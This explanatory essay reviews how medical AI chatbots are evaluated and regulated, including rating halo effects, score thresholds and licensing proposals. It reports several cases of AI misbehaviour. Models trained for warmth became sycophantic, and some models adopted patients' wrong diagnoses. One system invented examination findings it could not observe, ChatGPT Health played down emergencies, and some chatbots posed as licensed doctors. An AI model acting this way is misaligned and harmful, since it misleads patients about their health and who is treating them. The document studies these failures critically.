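The models in the Oxford study date from 2024, and apparently no one has published a repeat with current models and human users. Newer models would almost certainly do better when tested without users. Bean and colleagues expected this too, but thought it unclear whether users would benefit. In *AI medical chatbots* (Salisbury, 2026), the BMJ columnist Helen Salisbury compares the gap between models' performance alone and with users to the gap between a drug's effects in a test tube and in the body.

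The closest thing to a replication is a larger trial registered by Huazhong University of Science and Technology, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*. It enrolled 6,360 people, compared AI-assisted searches for health information with ordinary internet searches, and finished in July 2025.

Other tests of newer systems don't involve users, so they can't show whether anyone would follow the systems' advice. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites one that used written cases, in which ChatGPT Health gave advice that wasn't urgent enough in 51.6% of clear emergencies and was too urgent in 64.8% of cases suitable for care at home.

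Asking more questions might reduce the loss that comes from incomplete stories. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) tested a chatbot called Wayfinding AI, which asks about the user's situation before giving a full answer. In a study of 130 people, users preferred it to the model it was based on and found its answers more helpful and better tailored to them. These results are users' opinions, so they don't establish that users understood more or made better decisions.

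People's opinions of a chatbot can improve without much change in their health. *Effectiveness of Communication Competence in AI Conversational Agents for Health* (Qin, Nan and colleagues, 2025) pooled experiments that gave chatbots better communication skills, such as empathy, explanation and open questions. Users' ratings rose by 0.45 on a standardised scale. The effect on health outcomes was 0.18, with a confidence interval from −0.13 to 0.50, so there may have been no effect or a fairly large one. The search for studies stopped at the end of 2023, so the review offers little evidence about current LLMs. Newer research hasn't filled the gap. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review from September 2026, found that studies of whether people follow a chatbot's advice mostly measured what people intended to do.

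### Simplified medical reports

Researchers can also test clarity without history-taking by asking an AI to explain a document that a doctor has already written. *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports* (Alabed, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies in which LLMs rewrote scan results for patients. Where the same people rated both versions, the rewritten reports scored 2 points higher for understanding on a five-point scale. The reading level fell by about five or six school grades on the Flesch-Kincaid scale, depending on the type of scan.

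The comparison favors the AI because radiologists write reports for other doctors. It shows that an LLM can translate jargon, but not that it explains a scan better than a physician would if asked to write for the patient. *Patient-Friendly Simplifications of Outpatient Reports Using Large Language Models via Few-Shot Prompting* (Reimann, Haug and colleagues, 2026) makes a fairer comparison, using older patients' clinic reports that human experts also simplified.

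Alabed and colleagues also found that 7.2% of rewritten reports contained an error, across thirteen studies. Only two studies gave a rate for clinically significant errors, which came to 0.9%. At that rate, about 90 of every 10,000 simplified reports would contain a clinically significant error, and patients would probably find those reports as easy to read as the rest.

*AI Simplifies Patients' Comprehension of CT Reports* (The ASCO Post, 2025) describes a Munich trial with 200 cancer patients who were having scans to see whether their disease had changed. The researchers assigned patients alternately to a standard report or to one that Llama 3.3 had simplified and a radiologist had reviewed. Median reading time fell from seven minutes to two, and patients with the simplified version reported much better comprehension and less mental effort. The average reading grade level fell from 13.7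 to 8.9, still well above the recommended sixth grade. The radiologists found factual errors in 6% of the simplified reports, omissions in 7% and inappropriate additions in 3%, and some of the errors and omissions were severe.

Patients in that trial knew which kind of report they had, and they judged their own comprehension. Self-assessment is also a weakness of *Large Language Model–Based Simplification of Digital Therapeutics Explanations*, which reports two randomised online experiments from June 2026. The experiments used explanations of treatments for insomnia and nicotine dependence. Simplification made people feel they understood more, but the paper leaves tests of what they knew to future research. Richter cites a study in which simplified pathology reports raised patients' comprehension scores from 5.23 to 7.98 out of 10 and cut consultation time by 70%, but Richter found no randomised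 trials of how LLMs affect communication.

Researchers could test understanding directly and cheaply by asking each cancer patient a few questions after they read the report, such as "Has the tumour grown since your last scan?", and checking the answers against the original. This would also catch patients who had correctly understood a report that contained a mistake. *Layperson-Friendly AI Translation of Medical Documents to Improve Doctor–Patient Communication* (Hasani, Richter and colleagues, 2025) describes plans for a different kind of test, using two randomised trials in neurosurgery. Patients will receive a plain-language version of their documents, checked by medical staff, before they see the doctor. The trials will measure whether this improves the conversation.

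### Low literacy, second languages and speech

The people who most need a clear explanation are often missing from these studies. According to Alabed and colleagues, 40% of UK adults struggle with health information and the average reading age is about nine. The simplified reports in Munich, at grade 8.9, would suit a reader of about fourteen. In the United States, *CARE-Bench* cites a survey published in 2006 in which 36% of adults had basic or lower health literacy. Only ten of the 38 radiology studies reported their readers' education, and in those ten, half the readers had been to university. Online studies such as the Oxford one also miss people who can't comfortably use a website.

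A readability formula can misjudge which words are easier for people reading in a second language. "Throw up" and "pass out" score as easier than "vomit" and "lose consciousness", but someone who learned English from a textbook may know only the longer terms. The formula's weights were fitted to English, so its grades mean little for other languages. An LLM may be able to write directly in the patient's language, which many physicians can't, but someone fluent in that language has to check the result for errors. Most of the evidence comes from English. Of the 38 radiology studies, 29 produced reports in English. One tested English, Spanish, Korean, Chinese and Swahili.

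Speech helps people who read poorly, but listeners can't go back over a sentence. A list of four warning signs that is easy to follow on a screen may be too much to remember from a call. Speed, accent and pauses also affect clarity, but a readability formula applied to the transcript doesn't measure them. A physician can see that a patient looks puzzled and explain again. To compare an AI's spoken explanations with a physician's, researchers would have to question patients after the call without letting them see a transcript.

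### Stating uncertainty without losing the message

A full explanation would tell the woman with the headache that she may not have the disease, that the blood test can occasionally be normal in people who do, and that steroids have side effects. She might want to know all of this, but if the doctor says it all before telling her to start the tablets today, she may not take in the instruction.

*CARE-Bench* gives the example of a user who writes only that they feel dizzy. If one side of their body is also weak, they need emergency care. If they skipped a meal and soon felt better, brief self-care advice may be enough. A reply that covers every possibility could be accurate but leave this person unsure what to do now. Asking about other symptoms would improve clarity more than simplifying the wording.

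When questions can't settle the diagnosis, the doctor can admit the doubt and still be definite about what to do, for example by saying, "We don't know yet whether it's the artery, but if it is, you could lose your sight, so start the tablets before the result comes back."

*Curbside Chatbots* (2026) gave 41 models the same mental health cases, worded as if they came from a clinician, a caregiver or the person affected. Many of the models gave clinicians something like a professional consultation and gave lay users simplified, hedged advice. Some difference is reasonable, since a patient can't prescribe their own treatment. But someone who is vaguely advised to "consider seeking support" doesn't learn how uncertain the situation is or what to do about it. The audit examined only the replies, so it can't show which kind lay users would have understood better.

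Teach-back could test whether the woman understood both parts of the message. After the consultation, she could be asked what she is going to do and how sure the doctor is that she has the disease. If she remembers only the plan, she may feel misled when the tests come back negative. If she remembers only that the doctor wasn't sure, she may wait for the results before taking the tablets, and lose her sight in the meantime.

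## Keeping style from standing in for accuracy

A doctor who is kind and easy to follow may get credit for clinical work they didn't do. A rater who liked the doctor but can't remember every question may judge the history-taking partly by that good impression. Psychologists call this a halo effect, where a rater's opinion of one quality affects their ratings of others that should be judged separately.

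Ratings can also change the AI. Developers often have people or other models rate an LLM's replies, then train it to write more like the ones that scored well. They may also test several versions and release the one that raters prefer. If raters notice kind wording more reliably than a missing question, both practices favour systems that word things kindly, whether or not they ask the right questions. A better rater could later correct a score distorted by a halo effect, but training on distorted scores builds the fault into the system, where it can affect patients.

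### How AMIE's training combined empathy and accuracy

AMIE's developers tried to reward both style and accuracy. AMIE practised through self-play, using simulated consultations in which it played the doctor, the patient and a critic. According to *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, each round of training used 11,686 of these dialogues, covering 5,230 medical conditions. The critic, which knew the correct diagnosis, assessed the doctor's empathy, professionalism and coherence, among other things, and told the doctor how to improve. The doctor then started again with the same patient.

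The developers also knew what was wrong with each invented patient, so they could check AMIE's diagnoses automatically. They filtered out dialogues without an accurate diagnosis. AMIE therefore shouldn't have learned from consultations that were charming but misdiagnosed the patient.

The filter had a narrower purpose than keeping patients safe, so a dialogue with the right diagnosis could pass even if the doctor never asked about suicidal thoughts or never told the patient when to go to hospital. The critic might have caught such omissions, but it was also AMIE and probably tended to miss some of the same things. The developers acknowledge that self-play could improve AMIE only as far as they could describe good dialogue to the critic and the critic could give useful feedback. Comparing versions trained with and without the filter would show how much it protected accuracy.

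### Articulate consultations with missing questions

The AI co-clinician study provides the clearest example of how a system's manner can fail to reflect its safety. Shah and colleagues found that the system stayed articulate even when it left out necessary questions, whereas the physicians' fluency varied with their confidence. The system therefore didn't give patients or raters the warning that a physician's hesitation can give when something may be wrong.

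On the case checklists, the AI scored 66.67% for red flags and the physicians 86.67%. In a case of depression, it did not screen properly for self-harm. In a case of shingles, it recognised the pattern of the rash but didn't ask the questions needed to rule out infectious causes. On treatment steps, the AI scored 69% and the physicians 88%, a wider gap than the roughly 8 points on the general scale for the management plan.

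The same residents filled in both forms, so a halo effect could explain why the AI did better on the general scale. But the forms also covered different things. A plan can seem sensible as a whole and still lack a step, and none of the fourteen general questions mentions red flags by name. The residents weren't simply won over by the AI's style, since they rated it well below the physicians for empathy.

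GPT-Realtime scored only 20% for red flags, less than a third of AI co-clinician's score. Yet empathy was the only general scale on which the two systems did not differ significantly, so anyone choosing between them on empathy alone would have seen little sign of the difference in safety.

AI co-clinician invented examination findings, including what a doctor would hear through a stethoscope, though it had no way of listening to the patient's chest. In a pancreatitis case, it inferred without checking that the patient had rebound tenderness, which is pain when a hand pressing on the abdomen lets go. Shah and colleagues call this "contextual completion" and attribute it to the way LLMs work. These models generate likely continuations of a text, and a typical account of pancreatitis might well include such a finding.

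An invented finding makes the examination sound thorough, so it can raise the score for style while lowering accuracy. A rater who reads only the system's summary would probably give it credit. Shah and colleagues give examples of the problem but don't report how often it occurs. They recommend that systems label each finding as observed, reported by the patient or inferred, and that evaluators get time-stamped records linking conclusions to what the camera and microphone picked up.

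### Training a model to sound warm

A problem in one system doesn't show that a warm style causes errors. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether it does. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations more warmly without changing the content. They then trained five models (GPT-4o, two Llama models, a Qwen model and a Mistral model) on the rewritten replies and measured how their answers changed.

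The warmer models made more mistakes. Their error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, a test based on medical licensing examinations, and by an average of 7.43 points across four tests, which also covered general knowledge, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories. (The paper's abstract gives a larger rise, of 10 to 30 points.) When the user also expressed sadness, the gap between the warm and original models widened to 11.9 points. This is worrying for medicine, where people often ask questions because they are upset.

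The researchers ruled out several other explanations. The warm models wrote shorter replies, but the average effect fell only to 6.99 points after adjustment for length. Four of the five did about as well as before on tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, so the training hadn't made them generally less capable. When the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style, accuracy mostly held steady or improved.

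The experiment shows that training for warmth alone can reduce accuracy, but not that a warm model has to be inaccurate. The training didn't reward correct answers, whereas AMIE's did. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or using examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists. They also suggest that raters who prefer warmth to correctness could be one source of the problem, but they didn't train the models on people's ratings, so the experiment didn't test this.

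All five models date from 2024, so the size of the effect in current models is uncertain. More sophisticated training might reduce it. Instructing three of the models to be warm, without retraining them, had a weaker and less consistent effect. A clinic that instructs a chatbot to be friendly should still check whether its medical answers have changed.

### Trust in inaccurate answers

Patients would be safer if they could tell when a pleasant reply was wrong. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, tested whether people could do this in three experiments, each with 100 members of the public. The questions came from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer patients. Four physicians judged the accuracy of an LLM's answers to the same questions, and the researchers sorted the answers into high and low accuracy.

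When participants didn't know who had written the replies, they rated the low-accuracy AI answers about as valid, trustworthy and complete as the doctors' answers. They also said they would be likely to follow the AI advice, some of which was potentially harmful. The low-accuracy answers averaged 40 words and the doctors' 47, so length doesn't explain the ratings. Participants found the low-accuracy answers slightly easier to understand, rating them 4.56 out of 5, compared with 4.32 for the doctors' answers.

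A reply counted as low accuracy if most of the physicians' verdicts were "maybe" or worse, so some of these replies were doubtful rather than plainly wrong. The researchers also didn't vary the style of a reply while keeping its facts the same, so the study shows that lay readers often failed to notice poor advice, but not that a good style caused them to miss it. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes, but there is little reason to think readers have become better at spotting them.

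### Agreeing with a patient's mistake

A system can also please people by agreeing with them, which researchers call sycophancy when it makes its answers less accurate. The warm models in the Oxford experiment were more sycophantic than the originals. When users stated a wrong belief, warmth training raised the error rate by 11 percentage points.

Newer models still give in to patients who insist on a wrong diagnosis, though the best do it less. Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *The Patient Is Always Right?*, gave nine models 1,391 written cases. A simulated patient then insisted on a wrong diagnosis over three turns, without adding any symptoms or test results. The models adopted the patient's diagnosis as their own first choice in 23.2% of conversations, and in 32.1% when it resembled the correct one. For these similar diagnoses, the rate was 10.7% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 15.7%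 for GPT-5.6 Luna, the models then used in the free versions of Claude and ChatGPT.

Some patients claimed to have a disease the researchers had made up. Gemma-3-27B, a 2025 Google model, accepted this diagnosis half the time, GPT-5.6 Luna 2.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 never. Across the nine models, wrong diagnoses were accepted more often, 43.0% of the time, when the patient described a rare condition and a long history of being dismissed by doctors. A good doctor would sympathise with that history and still say what the evidence showed.

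The models also changed their leading diagnosis when the patient offered no alternative. A patient who only expressed mild doubt prompted a change more often than most of the patients who proposed a diagnosis. Some of these changes may have been improvements, because many cases were difficult and a model's first answer could be wrong. Adopting the patient's mistaken diagnosis is harder to excuse. No physicians took the test, so it can't show whether they would have resisted better.

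*Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) found much lower rates with five open-weight (downloadable) models. Users made false claims about medical questions with settled answers. The models gave in 2.53% of the time when the claim was in the user's first message, and 6.99% when the user challenged a correct answer the model had already given. Putting the correct answer in the model's instructions reduced the rate for such challenges only from 7.80% to 6.30%. Uncertain diagnoses probably leave more room for persuasion than settled facts, which may explain much of the difference between the two studies.

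### A clear warning followed by advice to wait

ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, provides a disputed example of good explanation and poor advice in the same reply. In a test by Ramaswamy and colleagues, its advice wasn't urgent enough in about half of emergencies. The test used 60 written cases under 16 conditions, which produced 960 responses, according to the abstract in University of Nebraska Medical Center's *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. DHInsights describes a case in which a patient had signs of early respiratory failure, and the system explained the danger but then advised the patient to wait.

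The system recognised classic emergencies such as stroke and anaphylaxis. But epocrates' *ChatGPT under triages high risk emergencies in structured evaluation* reports that its advice shifted markedly towards less urgent care when the case included someone playing down the symptoms (odds ratio 11.7). This resembles sycophancy, since the system seems to have given a reassuring opinion more weight than the symptoms.

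Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, argue that the test produced many of the errors. The prompts required the system to choose one of four lettered options without asking questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave newer general models an asthma case 25 times with lettered options and 25 times with free-text answers. GPT-5.2 chose the right letter in 4 trials but recommended emergency care in all 25 when it could answer in its own words. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 correct answers to 25. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

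They couldn't test ChatGPT Health because it wasn't available in Australia, so their results don't show whether it judges urgency accurately. When they used the original study's own prompts for two emergencies, GPT-5.2 was right in all 32 trials, but Claude Opus 4.6 in only 16. In their wider set of 17 cases, written as a patient might write them, the five models still gave the wrong level of urgency about 30% of the time. The prompt's format clearly affects accuracy, but the effect depends on the model and the case.

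Both studies show why evaluators should score what a patient would do after reading the reply. A rater impressed by the explanation might credit the system with recognising respiratory failure, while the patient follows the last sentence and stays at home. Scoring only the lettered option could instead penalise a system whose written advice would have sent the patient to hospital.

### When manner and accuracy improve together

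In several studies, the AI had a better manner than physicians and was also more accurate. Over typed chat, AMIE outscored physicians on both diagnosis and empathy. In *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations*, AMIE's first diagnosis was correct in 91% of cases, compared with 77% for the physicians. Evaluators also scored it higher on treatment planning (79% to 67%) and empathy. A halo effect can't easily explain the lead in diagnosis, because the evaluators compared each answer with a reference diagnosis set in advance.

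These results are strong evidence against the idea that developers must trade accuracy for warmth. They don't show that AMIE's manner is a good guide to its accuracy in a particular consultation. A system can be warmer and more accurate than physicians on average, yet be just as warm when it is wrong. The video study's data could help settle this. If AMIE's empathy ratings were as high in the nine cases where its first diagnosis was wrong as in the other 91, patients couldn't judge its accuracy from its manner. Evaluators did note that AMIE failed to give advice about red flags in some consultations.

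A good manner may also improve accuracy by helping patients to speak. The man with back pain who was too embarrassed to mention his bladder might tell a doctor who asked kindly. This is plausible, but the AI studies provide little direct evidence for it because most used actors following a script. The experiment in which people described their symptoms less well to what they believed was a chatbot did not vary the listener's warmth.

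### Averages and minimum scores

Even when every rating is accurate, averaging them can let a pleasant manner make up for dangerous omissions. Suppose a clinic is choosing between two systems with these invented scores out of 100.

| System | Empathy | Clarity | Red flags | Average | At least 80 for red flags? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 90 | 60 | 81.7 | No |
| B | 75 | 75 | 90 | 80.0 | Yes |

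System A has the higher average score. If the clinic requires a score of at least 80 for red flags, only B qualifies. The woman with the headache would be safer with B, even if she preferred talking to A.

The clinic could instead give red flags more weight. Let *w* be the share of the total that depends on red flags, with empathy and clarity splitting the rest equally. Their average is 92.5 for A and 75 for B, so A's lead is

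(1 − *w*)(92.5 − 75) − *w*(90 − 60) = 17.5 − 47.5*w*

B therefore wins once *w* exceeds 17.5 / 47.5, or about 37%. With equal weights, *w* is 33%, so a small change reverses the result. But in any weighted average, a high score on one quality can make up for a low score on another. If red flags counted for half the total, a system that scored 100 for empathy, 100 for clarity and 70 for red flags would get 85 and beat B's 82.5.

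Some examinations for physicians limit how far strength in one skill can make up for weakness in another. In PACES, candidates must reach a minimum mark in each of seven skills as well as pass overall, so high marks for managing patients' concerns can't make up for failing clinical judgement, or vice versa. The AI studies used scales from PACES but not this rule. They report whether the AI or the physicians scored higher on each scale, so a system can outscore physicians on nearly all of them without anyone deciding whether its weakest result was acceptable.

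A minimum score is meaningful only if it is tested on enough cases. In the co-clinician study, the 95% confidence interval for the physicians' red flag score ran from 76.67% to 95.00%, so thirty consultations were too few to show that even the physicians would reliably exceed 80%. If their true average were 86.67%, a rough calculation suggests that raising the lower end of the interval to 80% would take about 57 independent consultations.

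An average score for red flags can also hide the worst consultations, so the same average can reflect quite different levels of danger to patients. AI co-clinician's 66.67% is consistent with 40 points out of 60, at two points per consultation. It could have earned these by getting full marks in twenty consultations and asking about no red flags in the other ten, or by getting full marks in ten and partly covering the red flags in the other twenty.

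A stricter rule would fail any consultation that missed an essential safety step and limit how many consultations could fail. Shah and colleagues had a basis for such a rule, because their checklists separated "non-negotiable" steps, such as recommending urgent care when needed, from elements where doctors could reasonably differ, but they still calculated each total by adding up the items.

### Testing the raters as well as the system

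A minimum score offers little protection if a halo effect has inflated the ratings. If raters liked System A's manner so much that they gave it 80 for red flags when it deserved 60, it would pass. One safeguard is to have different people judge content and manner. A physician could check a plain list of the questions asked and the advice given, while patients or actors rated the conversation. Whoever prepared the list would have to take care not to leave out mistakes or tidy up confusing advice.

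The video study of AMIE only partly separated scoring clinical work from rating empathy, because the physicians who scored the clinical checklists also rated empathy. They gave AMIE a significant lead for empathy, but the actors did not. One possible reason is that the physicians admired AMIE's clinical work and rated its empathy higher as a result, which would be a halo effect from clinical work to style rather than the reverse.

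Comparing replies of similar length would remove one cue that can make a writer seem caring. That wouldn't be enough alone, because participants in Shekar and colleagues' study trusted poor answers that were no longer than the doctors'.

A more direct test is to plant errors in replies and see whether raters notice. Researchers could write four versions of the advice to the woman with the headache. Two would correctly tell her to go to hospital if her sight dimmed, and two would wrongly tell her to lie down. Each pair would have one warm version and one plain one. Different raters would score each version for clinical accuracy. The table shows an invented set of average scores out of 5.

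| Style | Correct advice | Wrong advice | Points lost for the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Warm | 4.4 | 3.2 | 1.2 |

Here warmth raises the score for correct advice by 0.4 points and for wrong advice by 1.2, without changing any clinical facts. These raters shouldn't judge accuracy from an overall impression. They might do better with a checklist on which they recorded where the reply told her to go. Someone would also need to confirm that the advice was unchanged in the warm versions, as Ibrahim and colleagues did by checking a random sample of 50 rewritten messages.

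Researchers can test the AI similarly by planting errors in what it reads. Manoranjan and colleagues used invented diseases, which no model could have a good reason to diagnose. Ping and colleagues had a physician check their false claims and replaced seven that failed. Genetic Literacy Project's *AI medical advice* (2026) describes a study by the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai and collaborators, in which nine models could repeat false medical claims that appeared in realistic hospital notes or social media discussions.

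Such tests need many different planted errors. Ping and colleagues found that sycophancy varied more between medical questions than between models, so a system might resist a short list of false claims because they happened to be easy. Developers could also train a system to reject a published list without making it better at rejecting new claims. An independent group could keep some of the errors secret and replace them regularly.

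## Deciding whether the standard should be the same

Even with accurate scores, a regulator still has to decide how good an AI must be before it talks to patients. The regulator could apply the physicians' standard, require more, accept less, or write a separate test for AI. Each option has serious supporters, who disagree partly because "standard" can mean either the conduct a patient deserves or the evidence a regulator should demand in advance.

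### The same standard

Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel want regulators to treat an AI much like a new doctor. They published their proposal in JAMA in April 2026, and Bergman explained it to Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health policy institute. The AI would first have to match the median recent human candidate on all three steps of the US Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) and on any relevant specialty examination. It would then work in a clinic under supervision, as resident physicians do, while clinicians reviewed its cases. If it did well enough, it would get a licence for particular tasks in that setting and have to renew it every year or two.

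The ethical case for a common standard starts with the patient's needs, which are the same whether she consults a chatbot or a physician. The woman with the two-week headache may go blind if the one she consults fails to ask about her sight. She deserves honesty and a clear explanation from either because she is ill and frightened. Anyone who proposes a lower standard for AI therefore has to explain why a patient who uses it deserves less.

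The physicians' standard includes things an AI may be unable to do. Howick's example is moral judgement when clinical guidelines conflict with a patient's values. If regulators required all of it, no AI would qualify, but if they dropped whatever AI can't do, the standard would no longer be the same as the physicians'. Bergman's answer is a limited licence, under which an AI might, for instance, take histories and recommend next steps but not prescribe without a clinician. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants already work within limits, and patients still expect courtesy and candour from them.

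A limited licence protects patients only if someone tests the work it covers. The USMLE's organisers dropped consultations with patient actors in 2021, so an AI could score above the median candidate without talking to a patient. Its conduct would be assessed only in the supervised period, when it would have to show "adequate performance". Bergman did not say whether that would include empathy or clarity.

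### A higher standard

The American College of Physicians would apply a stricter rule to AI than to any physician. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, by Emanuel and Khosla, quotes its position that AI "should be limited to a supportive role in clinical decision-making". Under that rule, an AI could not decide alone, however well it scored. Similarly, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state in April to suspend a pilot in which an AI renews prescriptions. They expressed concern that the AI would act without the necessary clinical oversight, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

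The best argument for holding medical AI to a higher standard than physicians is that one system's fault repeats across many patients. A physician who never asks about sight endangers the patients of one practice, while a chatbot that never asks endangers every user for whom the question matters. A patient who goes back to the same chatbot for a second opinion will probably not be asked that time either.

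If a doctor makes no dangerous omissions in a test of 300 consultations, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, because the upper 95% limit after *n* faultless consultations is roughly 3/*n*. That would mean up to 30 dangerous omissions for a physician who goes on to see 3,000 patients, and up to 10,000 for an AI that passes the same test and sees a million. It is very unlikely that 333 physicians who had each passed the test, and who together saw a million patients, would all be as bad as the test allows, but a single AI might be. Lowering the AI's limit to 30 omissions in a million consultations would require a test of 100,000 faultless consultations.

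No one could run a test of that size with patient actors, so monitoring after release would have to provide much of the evidence. The argument is also a reason to ask for more evidence, not to expect a kinder or clearer consultation than a good physician would give.

A second argument is that no regulator can strike an AI off. Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025), in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, consider licensing AI as a way round this. According to Penn LDI's summary, a digital board could put a system on probation, require the developer to fix it, or revoke its licence, and a hospital could switch it off. A fix could reach every copy at once, much faster than retraining thousands of doctors. However, the threat of losing a licence, which makes doctors careful, can only influence the company behind the software. *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*,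 an editorial in the journal that published the proposal, warns that it would be difficult to define who is responsible and to find regulators with enough expertise.

Emanuel, who also co-wrote the licensing proposal, and Khosla, a venture capitalist, object to the College's rule for another reason. They argue that once AI alone consistently outperforms physicians, having a physician correct it tends to make the results worse. Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, replies that medicine's decades of experience measuring quality are a reason for caution. Emanuel and Khosla base their prediction on five tasks, which include eliciting information but not explaining things or responding to distress. Even a physician who adds nothing to the diagnosis might be the one who notices that the patient hasn't understood it.

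### A standard relative to the alternative

Many people who consult an AI have no physician available, and some companies argue that AI should be compared with having no physician. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) quotes Luis Wenus, who runs Nolla Health, as saying that AI will matter most when it helps people get care they would otherwise go without. Doctronic, the company behind the prescription-renewal pilot, makes a similar case in its proposal, included in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). All but five Utah counties have at least some areas with a shortage of primary care physicians, and clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. Doctronic concludes that routine renewals carry less risk and should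 face less regulatory scrutiny.

Both companies have products to sell, but the state has reasoned in much the same way. In its *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether Doctronic's AI should need access to a patient's existing records. It compared the benefits of access with the information clinicians usually have when they renew a prescription. This comparison is sensible because a rule that physicians routinely fail to meet could keep a useful service from patients without making them safer.

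The weakness of the relative standard is that people usually have other options. They can search the internet, ask a pharmacist or go to an emergency department. In the Oxford study, members of the public did no better with 2024 chatbots than with their normal methods, so those chatbots failed even this lower standard. Advice can also be worse than none if it reassures someone who would otherwise have sought help. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports a claim that ChatGPT's advice led a man to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs). The allegation is unproven, but a comparison with "no care" would miss this kind of harm.

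A relative standard could also become permanent. Emanuel and Khosla note that Wachter expects care from AI alone to be medicine's "economy class". If an AI treats patients in a rural county short of doctors, the health system has less reason to recruit a doctor there, and people can keep comparing the AI with no care at all. The shortage might justify a less thorough service for a time, but it wouldn't justify misleading patients about who is treating them.

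### A different test

Shah and colleagues come closest to arguing that AI needs a test of its own. Examinations for people assume that a candidate who communicates well is also well trained, but this assumption failed for AI co-clinician, which communicated fluently even when it left things out. They also warn that a general scale could miss errors such as mistaking pain on the left of the abdomen for pain on the right. They therefore want case checklists used alongside general scales, and they think AI is safest working with a physician.

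Physicians make mistakes of this kind too, so if only the AI faces the additional checks, nobody can say whether it is more dangerous. If AI had a separate test, developers could also help write it to suit their products. In the interview with Penn LDI, Bressman urged states that experiment with licensing to set clear standards themselves instead of leaving that to developers.

Shah and colleagues avoided the first problem by scoring their physicians on the same case checklists as the AI, so their position is compatible with requiring the same conduct from both. A regulator can expect an AI to ask about red flags, as a physician should, without treating its fluent manner as evidence that it will.

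### Duties that ratings don't cover

In the 2025 typed-chat study, the researchers told AMIE not to reveal that it was an AI. This suited the experiment because the patients were actors and the researchers wanted ratings unaffected by opinions of AI. A clinic that gave AMIE the same instruction would deceive patients about something that may affect what they disclose and whether they follow the advice. When Brodeur and colleagues tested AMIE with real patients in Boston, every patient signed a consent form first.

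Judging by the label experiments, people probably rate an AI lower for empathy when they know it is an AI. A score from a study that hid AMIE's identity may therefore be higher than patients would give it in proper use, when they are told what it is. Evaluators who want to predict how patients will respond should disclose that the system is an AI, even though this makes a blinded comparison with physicians impossible.

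A physician must also answer for harm. In the Doctronic pilot, patients keep the right to sue the company, but Utah agreed not to discipline doctors merely for being the named prescriber on these renewals, as long as they have no direct contact with the patient. The company must report harm to the state, but the agreement doesn't require it to explain the harm to the patient or apologise, both of which the GMC requires of doctors in the UK. Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) quotes Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, as saying that the courts haven't yet decided whether the company bears the responsibility that normally falls on the doctor who signs. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI, which may compensate a patient, but an insurer can't tell her what went wrong or make sure it doesn't happen to another patient.

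Under Bressman's licensing scheme, liability would depend on how independently the AI worked. The supervising clinician and institution would be liable for higher-risk functions, and the developer would become liable as the AI gained autonomy. This is clearer than the current situation, although a clinician who supervises hundreds of conversations a day might be accepting liability for work they can't check properly.

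Raters can't assess confidentiality either, because a transcript doesn't show where the patient's information goes afterward. Many of the Boston patients were unsure that AMIE would keep their information private. The Utah agreement prohibits Doctronic from selling users' data or using it for advertising, even in anonymous form. Before the conversation about a renewal begins, Doctronic must also explain how it will use and share the data.

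Follow-up depends on records and on someone to act on them. The same agreement exempts Doctronic's AI from a telehealth provider's usual duty to keep medical records and make them available to patients. The State of Utah seems to have recognised the problem, because its slides list better use of health records and better continuity of care among later improvements to the pilot.

### The law and professional guidance in late 2026

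Several American states have acted against chatbots that pose as doctors. On 1 May 2026, the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) accused the company behind Character.AI, a site where users talk to invented characters, of practising medicine unlawfully. The statute it quotes forbids practising medicine, or attempting to offer it, without a licence, and the state doesn't have to prove that anyone was injured. In June, White's *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors* (2026) found chatbots on five other sites that claimed Pennsylvania medical licences and supplied false licence numbers. White had asked for the numbers and sometimes had to create the doctor character, so the test shows that these chatbots can be prompted to impersonate doctors, but not how often they do so unprompted.

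The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) prohibits an AI product or its advertising from implying that a licensed person is providing the advice. Each use of a prohibited term counts as a separate violation, and the licensing boards can go to court to stop violations. Staff at the Medical Board of California (2025) thought existing law already prohibited this conduct in medicine, but supported the bill because it would clarify the rule and extend the powers of some other health boards. A separate California law requires clinics, with some exemptions, to label clinical messages written by AI and tell patients how to reach a human. A chatbot that did not disclose that it was AI might not violate the ban on impersonation, but a clinic using it could violate the labelling law.

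By November 2026, Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont had banned AI therapy chatbots, according to *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026). A ban is the most extreme form of the higher standard, because it applies even to a chatbot that scores well for empathy.
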